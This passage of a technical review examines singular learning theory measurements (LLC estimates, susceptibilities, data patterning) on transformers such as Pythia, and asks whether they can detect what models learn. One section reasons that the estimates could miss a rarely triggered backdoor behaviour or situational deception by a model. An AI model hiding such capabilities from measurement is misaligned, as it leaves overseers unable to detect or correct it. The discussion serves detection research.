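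Chen and Murfet then rank the modes by singular value, choose a cutoff and drop every mode below it. The result may include negative "probabilities", so they consider only the valid distributions they can build from the remaining modes and choose the one closest to the real distribution. They call this the effective distribution. It keeps the dominant patterns of the text but loses the fine detail.

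### The bound

A model has one loss on the real distribution and another, the effective loss, on the effective distribution. Chen and Murfet make two assumptions about them, which must hold throughout the region that the sampler explores:

- The slopes (gradients) of the two losses differ by less than a constant $A$.
- The two losses themselves differ by less than a constant $B$.

The idea behind the first is that the model cannot currently learn the small modes, perhaps because it has no capacity left for rare bigrams or because it must learn coarser distinctions first. They offer only a plausibility argument for the second, and it treats every dropped mode as an absolute bigram. They did not measure $A$ or $B$ in any model.

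The proof compares two samplers that start at $w^*$ and receive identical noise, one using the real loss and the other the effective loss. At each step the difference in slopes pushes them apart by an amount that depends on $A$. Once they are apart, they also experience different slopes because they are in different places, and a constant $M$ limits how fast the slope can change with distance. Meanwhile γ pulls both back towards $w^*$. If this pull is strong enough, the gap between the samplers never exceeds a fixed size. A third constant, $Q$, which limits how steep the loss can be, converts the gap into a difference in loss. With a constant step size, and leaving out error terms that can be made as small as desired, the result is

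$$\left|\hat\lambda - \hat\lambda_{\text{eff}}\right| < \frac{n\beta\,Q\,A}{\gamma/(n\beta) - M} + 2\,n\beta\,B$$

where $\hat\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ is the estimate from the effective loss. If $A$ and $B$ are small, the two estimates are nearly the same, and someone who sees only the estimate cannot tell whether the small modes were in the data. The bound holds with high probability for large enough datasets and batches. The authors call the need for large batches a weakness, since the point of SGLD is to use small ones.

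This partly solves the puzzle. Parameters that are not at a minimum of the real loss may be at a minimum of the effective loss, and the estimates for the two losses are nearly the same. But Chen and Murfet say only that this is more reasonable to expect, and that they have not completely resolved the matter. The first assumption also limits how much the theorem can explain. Because the slopes of the two losses differ by less than $A$, the effective loss can be flat at $w^*$ only if the slope of the real loss there is below $A$. A model on a steep slope needs a large $A$, which makes the bound weak. The theorem also compares one estimate with another, so it does not establish that either equals a true learning coefficient.

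### Whether the condition holds in practice

Chen and Murfet report using $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$ in recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. This makes $\gamma/(n\beta)$ equal to 30, so the theorem applies only if $M$ is below 30. With illustrative values of $M = 20$ and $Q = 10$, the bound is $10A + 20B$, so $A = 0.05$ and $B = 0.025$ would keep the two estimates within 1 of each other. The guarantee weakens quickly as $M$ approaches 30, and at $M = 29$ the first term is $100A$.

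The value for $Q$ is reasonable, since other researchers have reported gradient norms below 10, apart from rare spikes, when training models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The value for $M$ is more doubtful. $M$ has to be at least as large as the strongest curvature of the loss anywhere in the region, and Chen and Murfet could not find a figure for a large transformer. The closest they cite is a maximum of 150, for a ResNet image classifier with only 270,000 parameters. If large language models are similar, the condition fails by a factor of five. They suggest halving $n\beta$ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120, the right order of magnitude but still below 150. Until someone measures the curvature, nobody knows whether the theorem applies to these experiments.

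Making γ stronger also has a cost, which a simple case makes clear. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature $h$ should add 1/2 to λ. With localisation, it adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. The theorem requires $n\beta M < \gamma$, so the pull towards $w^*$ must be stronger than the pull of the loss in every direction. Each direction then contributes less than 1/4, and the whole estimate is less than half the true λ. At least for quadratic losses, then, the theorem applies only where the estimator is badly biased.

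The tests on deep linear networks used very different settings. For the larger networks, Lau and colleagues set γ to 1 and used a million examples with $\beta = 1/\log n$. This makes $\gamma/(n\beta)$ about 0.000014, and the theorem would apply only if $M$ were smaller than that, which is hardly realistic. The theorem is therefore not useful for the settings that researchers have checked against known values, and those checks are little evidence about the settings for Pythia. The proof also covers only plain SGLD, not the RMSProp version that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend. I think this supports Murfet's caution about absolute values. An estimate from a large language model is better understood as a measure of how the loss responds to disturbance at a chosen scale than as a measure of λ itself.

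### Inverse temperature as a resolution setting

β multiplies both terms of the bound. To raise β and keep the same guarantee, one has to reduce $A$ and $B$, which means moving the cutoff so that the effective distribution keeps more of the small modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that β controls the resolution of the measurement. At a low β the estimate reflects only coarse patterns, and as β rises, rarer bigrams begin to count.

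The theorem only partly supports this. It limits how much the small modes can matter at a given β, but a looser limit at a higher β doesn't prove that the estimate will detect them. The quadratic case gives a more direct reason to expect that it will. A direction starts to contribute noticeably once its curvature is comparable to $\gamma/(n\beta)$, so raising β or lowering γ brings shallower directions into the estimate.

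Two papers from 2026 confirm that the estimates depend strongly on γ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports estimates for a single trained model under many sampler settings. The estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ at each step size tested, so it did not settle at one value over any range of γ. The paper concludes that researchers should compare estimates only when the settings are identical, and that exact comparisons with theoretical values are complicated. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* treats the radius of localisation as a choice of scale and recommends measuring at several radii to find features that persist. Running the sampler for longer cannot replace this, because it tests only whether the estimate at one scale is stable. According to Chen and Murfet, as of 2025 researchers working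 on transformers had hardly studied the effect of varying β except to choose a convenient value.

Chen and Murfet's result suggests that an estimate could miss a dangerous capability that is rarely triggered, though they do not discuss such capabilities. Suppose a model learns to behave differently after a trigger phrase that appears in one context in a million, and that some of its parameters affect nothing else. The loss is an average over all contexts, so if the curvature in those parameters were 30 on the triggering contexts, it would be 0.00003 overall. At the Pythia settings, the quadratic formula gives a contribution of 0.0000005 per direction, which would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Raising this to 1/4 would require increasing $n\beta$ a millionfold, and experimenters moved away from high values because the sampler behaves worse there.

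But a rare behaviour may also depend on larger modes. A model that deceives people in unusual circumstances may draw on the same knowledge of people it uses to predict ordinary dialogue. The estimate could detect that knowledge as it forms, but researchers couldn't tell from it what the model might use the knowledge for. They could also run the sampler on text in which the trigger is common. If an absolute bigram goes from one sequence in a million to one in a hundred, its singular value rises from 0.001 to 0.1. But to choose that text, they would already have to suspect what the model had learned.

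## Measurements in trained language models

LLC estimates change as a language model trains, whether or not they are close to the true λ. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether these changes correspond to what the model is learning. They trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on text from the Pile for 50,000 steps. It had two layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, but no MLP blocks, which full-size models use to process each position separately. Other researchers had already shown how models of this kind learn from their context, so the team knew some of the structures to look for.

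### Five stages in a small transformer

The team estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped changing. They used these plateaus to divide training into five stages, then searched for changes in the model's behaviour and structure that coincided with each stage.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the model learned |
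|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one (bigrams) |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The model's predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies in the text at the end of the first stage. During the second stage, removing its positional information began to hurt its predictions, and it became much better at predicting frequent short sequences. The induction circuit, which lets a model repeat a pattern from earlier in the text, formed during the third and fourth stages. Suppose the text contains "the cat" and later "the" again. A previous-token head has recorded, at the position of "cat", that "the" came just before, and an induction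 head finds this record and predicts "cat".

The heads in this circuit began to pass information to each other during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. A safety team would want this kind of early sign, but it came from a score designed to detect connections between heads, not from the LLC.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. The third and fourth stages of its training are perhaps the most interesting for alignment. Over these two stages, the loss fell by only 0.12, while the estimated LLC fell by about 56. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at learning from examples with unusually large inputs, and this decline was not visible in the loss. Many weights in the model's final normalisation layer also went to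 zero, which made the model's output insensitive to many other parameters and may explain part of the fall in the LLC.

The team found similar stages when it repeated training from other random starting points. But the fifth stage has no explanation in either model, so a stage in the LLC curve doesn't always lead researchers to an identifiable structure. The team describes its evidence as suggestive and has not shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure. It also expects only large developments to produce visible plateaus.

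To see finer detail, researchers have refined the LLC by varying the weights of a single component, such as one attention head, or by measuring the loss on a particular kind of text. They have also developed a related measurement, the susceptibility. When disturbing a head's weights raises the overall loss, the head's susceptibility for a given token shows whether the loss on that token rises by more or less than average. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) mapped tokens by their susceptibilities. A group of spacing tokens stood out, which led the researchers to a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces.

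That is good evidence that these tools can find something nobody was looking for. However, a single pattern, in which all the heads respond in the same direction, accounted for about 95% of the variation in susceptibilities at the end of training. The differences between heads are in the remaining 5% or so. Wang and colleagues also used the same 3-million-parameter model as the original study and several papers in between, so much of the detailed evidence comes from one small architecture.

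### Compression in models with billions of parameters

Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares LLC estimates with another quantity that should grow with λ, which is how precisely a computer has to store the model's weights.

Their argument is fairly simple. Suppose a model has $d$ weights, and the computer rounds each one to a grid with spacing $h$. Rounding then places the model somewhere in a cell of volume about $h^d$. The settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum occupy a volume of about $\epsilon^\lambda$. If the cell has to be no larger than this region, the number of bits needed per weight is about

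$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

A model with twice the λ should therefore need about twice as many bits per weight. The argument is informal, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the region.

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers found the smallest number of grid values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC generally needed more values. Over a large part of training the relationship was close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 for the models in the main comparison. (An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit.)

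Urdshals and colleagues call this an independent check on LLC estimates at this scale, and an encouraging sign for applying SLT to large networks. It does show that the estimates behave sensibly in models about 2,000 times larger than the one with five stages. But the high $R^2$ is less impressive because both quantities rise steadily during training, and the fits leave out some checkpoints. The check is also not entirely independent, because rounding slightly changes the weights, so both measurements depend on how much the loss rises when the weights move.

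It is also unclear what the straight line describes. The paper's introduction says the LLC is linear in the number of bits, as the formula predicts, but the results section describes a linear relationship with the number of grid values, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. The two would be hard to tell apart over a narrow range. The main limitations the authors name are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

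### A test against a known circuit

Compression concerns the model as a whole. To find out whether SLT's measurements correspond to particular mechanisms in a large model, researchers need to compare them with a circuit identified by other means. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports the first such comparison in a pretrained language model. All three authors work at the University of California, Los Angeles, so the test also comes from outside Timaeus.

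They studied how Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, completes strings of nested brackets. The model has to predict which of four closing brackets matches the most recent unmatched opening one. Its accuracy is only 59.5%, though most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too.

The researchers first found the circuit without using SLT. They set the output of each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) to zero and measured how much the predictions changed, a procedure called ablation. Using this and other interventions and probes, they identified 26 components that work in five steps, from encoding the brackets to writing the answer. When they removed the part of the signal that represents the stack of open brackets, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy almost unchanged.

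They then measured the loss landscape around each component at all 154 of Pythia's saved checkpoints. Instead of the usual loss, they used the difference between the perturbed model's predictions and the original model's. This difference is zero when the weights are unchanged, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, and the local-minimum puzzle that Chen and Murfet tried to explain does not arise. If the loss is quadratic, each direction adds at most 1/2 to the LLC estimate, depending on how its curvature compares with $\gamma/(n\beta)$. At a low β, each direction's contribution is proportional to its curvature, so the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, the Fisher trace. At a high β, each direction with enough curvature adds about 1/2, so the estimate is about half the number of these directions. Ji and colleagues call the second version the large-temperature count, although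 a high β means a low temperature.

#### Does the LLC add anything to curvature?

The quadratic formula was nearly exact for disturbances small enough to preserve the model's predictions. Correcting for the loss's departure from a quadratic shape typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%, even at a fairly high β. The count kept growing as β increased and did not settle at a definite number, because the curvatures range continuously from steep to nearly flat, with no gap between the directions that matter and those that don't.

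This doesn't refute SLT, which defines λ in the limit of vanishing tolerance, where directions that look flat at any practical scale can matter. But the singular part of the theory contributed very little to what the researchers could measure for single components. They found a little more when they disturbed components in pairs. A measure that goes beyond curvature, tracking how one component changes the network's response to another, correlated at about 0.15 with the extra effect of ablating both together, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

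Some evidence points the other way. In the small regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that standard summaries of curvature did not show the stage boundaries that were clear in the LLC. The LLC may combine the curvatures more usefully than those summaries do, or the sampler may have moved far enough to leave the quadratic region. Splitting the LLC estimates into a quadratic part and a remainder, as Ji's team did, would help to decide between these explanations.

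#### Geometry and causal effect during training

Next, the researchers asked whether a component's geometry changed when its influence on the predictions changed. They compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints and controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. This is a much harder test than correlating two quantities that both rise during training. The median partial rank correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in the ablation effect was 0.51, where 1 would mean that both sets of changes had the same order. For the 33 components that the researchers measured again on fresh inputs, the median was 0.55 on both the original and the fresh inputs.

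But most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. The correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's own ablation effect with the median effect over all components, and 0.26 when they used the effect of a random other component instead. The Fisher trace therefore shows fairly well when components in general are gaining or losing influence, but is much worse at showing which ones.

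A simpler measure, the curvature in the one direction that scales a component's whole output up or down, picked out individual components almost perfectly. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. This is unsurprising because ablation scales the same output to zero. Scaling a component's output is also an ordinary intervention that doesn't require SLT.

The large-temperature count was more specific to each component than the Fisher trace, but it worked poorly for components inside the circuit, where it would have been most useful. Its correlation with changes in the ablation effect was only 0.09 for those components, compared with 0.47 for components outside the circuit. Once a direction is steep enough to count, making it steeper adds almost nothing to the count. An example in the paper's appendix shows that the true λ is also insensitive to such changes.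 If a component's output is $s\theta$, with θ a parameter trained to 1, then λ is 1/2 for any positive $s$, while the effect of removing the component is $s^2/2$, which can grow much larger without any change in λ. For alignment, this suggests that the LLC could miss a capability that grows stronger after its structure has formed.

Looking at one component at a time can also miss redundancy. The eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than expected from removing each one separately. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of the separate effects (0.71), but hardly at all with changes in the joint effect (0.03).

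#### How far the sampler moves

The paper also raises a serious doubt about plain SGLD, the standard sampler. With the settings Ji and colleagues had calibrated for this model, SGLD typically moved weights by 4.8 times their usual size. With the settings of Timaeus's reference software, it moved them by three to seven times, depending on the step size, and no run stayed in the region where the model's predictions are preserved. To keep a weight within about 5% of its usual size, γ, the strength of the pull back to the starting point, would have to be around 700,000. At that strength, the loss hardly affects the sampler, so the samples reflect only the noise and the pull. By comparison, Chen and Murfet used a γ of 300 for their larger Pythia model.

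Such large movements can ruin the model's predictions. With the team's calibrated settings, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6 when the sampler varied all the weights. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.8. If the sampler always reaches a loss this high, the sampled loss is roughly constant, and the LLC estimate becomes little more than the negative of the training loss, rising whenever the model's own loss falls. Over all of training, the estimate for the full model did have a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss, although a constant sampled loss explained it much less well after step 2,000.

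This cannot fully explain the earlier stages. In one stage of the small language model and two stages of the regression model, the estimated LLC fell while the loss was also falling. If the estimate had simply mirrored the loss, it would have risen. The warning also does not directly apply to the compression results, because Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler that adapts its step sizes, whereas Ji's team tested plain SGLD. Still, a smooth and plausible LLC curve does not show that the sampler stayed near the model. Researchers would also need to report how far the weights moved and whether the model's predictions stayed intact.

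#### Transfer to ordinary text

At the end of training, with a sampler that did stay close to the model, the LLC estimates ranked the 144 components similarly to ablation on the artificial bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16, and it was slightly negative for attention heads alone. The natural-text sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and nobody had identified a circuit for brackets in natural text.

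The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers disturbed the weights, which is unrelated to the text. When they disturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to their usual size, the two correlations were 0.86 and 0.56. The theoretical λ does not depend on the units used to measure the parameters, but practical estimates do. The comparison covers one model and one main task, so it isn't clear which choice would work better elsewhere.

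### Choosing data to steer training

The most direct test of whether SLT can help control training is to intervene and see whether the predicted structure forms. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this by changing the training data. They first measure susceptibilities, which predict how a small change in the weight given to each piece of data would alter the model's internal measurements. If a matrix $\chi$ holds these susceptibilities, a change in the data $dh$ should produce the structural change $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. Running the calculation backwards gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired structural change:

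$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a general matrix has.

Their first experiment used the 3-million-parameter language model again. One pattern in the susceptibilities linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. Giving the corresponding tokens more weight made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. The method's contribution is that the researchers could use the measurements to identify these tokens, since one might expect extra training on repeated sequences to have this effect anyway. In smaller checks, the researchers also stunted the structure for counting spaces and grew a similar one for delimiters such as brackets.

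The second experiment is closer to the alignment problem, because the training data did not determine which of two algorithms the model should learn. Small transformers had to classify bracket strings. They could check whether the brackets were correctly nested, or just whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both algorithms classified the training data perfectly, but they give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has one of each but is not correctly nested.

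When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. If λ for the unwanted solution rises by Δλ, the posterior odds against it are multiplied by about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. With 10,000 examples, an increase of 0.5 multiplies those odds by about 100. Wang and Murfet therefore measured how each training example affected the LLC of each solution, and adjusted the data to make the unwanted solution more complex. The most useful examples were strings of brackets that were almost correctly nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When they retrained models on the adjusted data, the share that learned each solution shifted as intended.

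This is better evidence for a practical use of SLT than a correlation between two curves, because the researchers used the theory to choose an intervention and the result went in the predicted direction. It also supports the assumption that SGD tends to find solutions the posterior favours, at least in this task, though Wang and Murfet still call that assumption a hypothesis. However, the researchers knew in advance which structures they wanted to change, and they needed trained examples of both solutions to compare their LLCs. A developer worried about an unknown misaligned value would have neither that knowledge nor those examples. The researchers also intervened only once, at the start of training, so the experiments did not test whether someone could detect an unwanted structure as it forms and adjust training in response.

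A follow-up by Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet applies patterning to biases in reward models, which score the outputs of other models during training. According to Ji's team, the work extends to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. That brings the method much closer to the systems alignment researchers worry about, although a known bias is still easier to target than an unknown value.

None of these studies used a change in the LLC to find a dangerous capability or a misaligned value before the model's behaviour revealed it. The regression transformer study comes closest, because the model's LLC fell as it became fragile on unusual inputs, but the researchers still needed a behavioural test to learn what had gone wrong. The same gap exists in interpretability more widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats developmental interpretability as one of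 six research orientations in its survey, and concludes that it is still unclear whether current methods are suited to the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.
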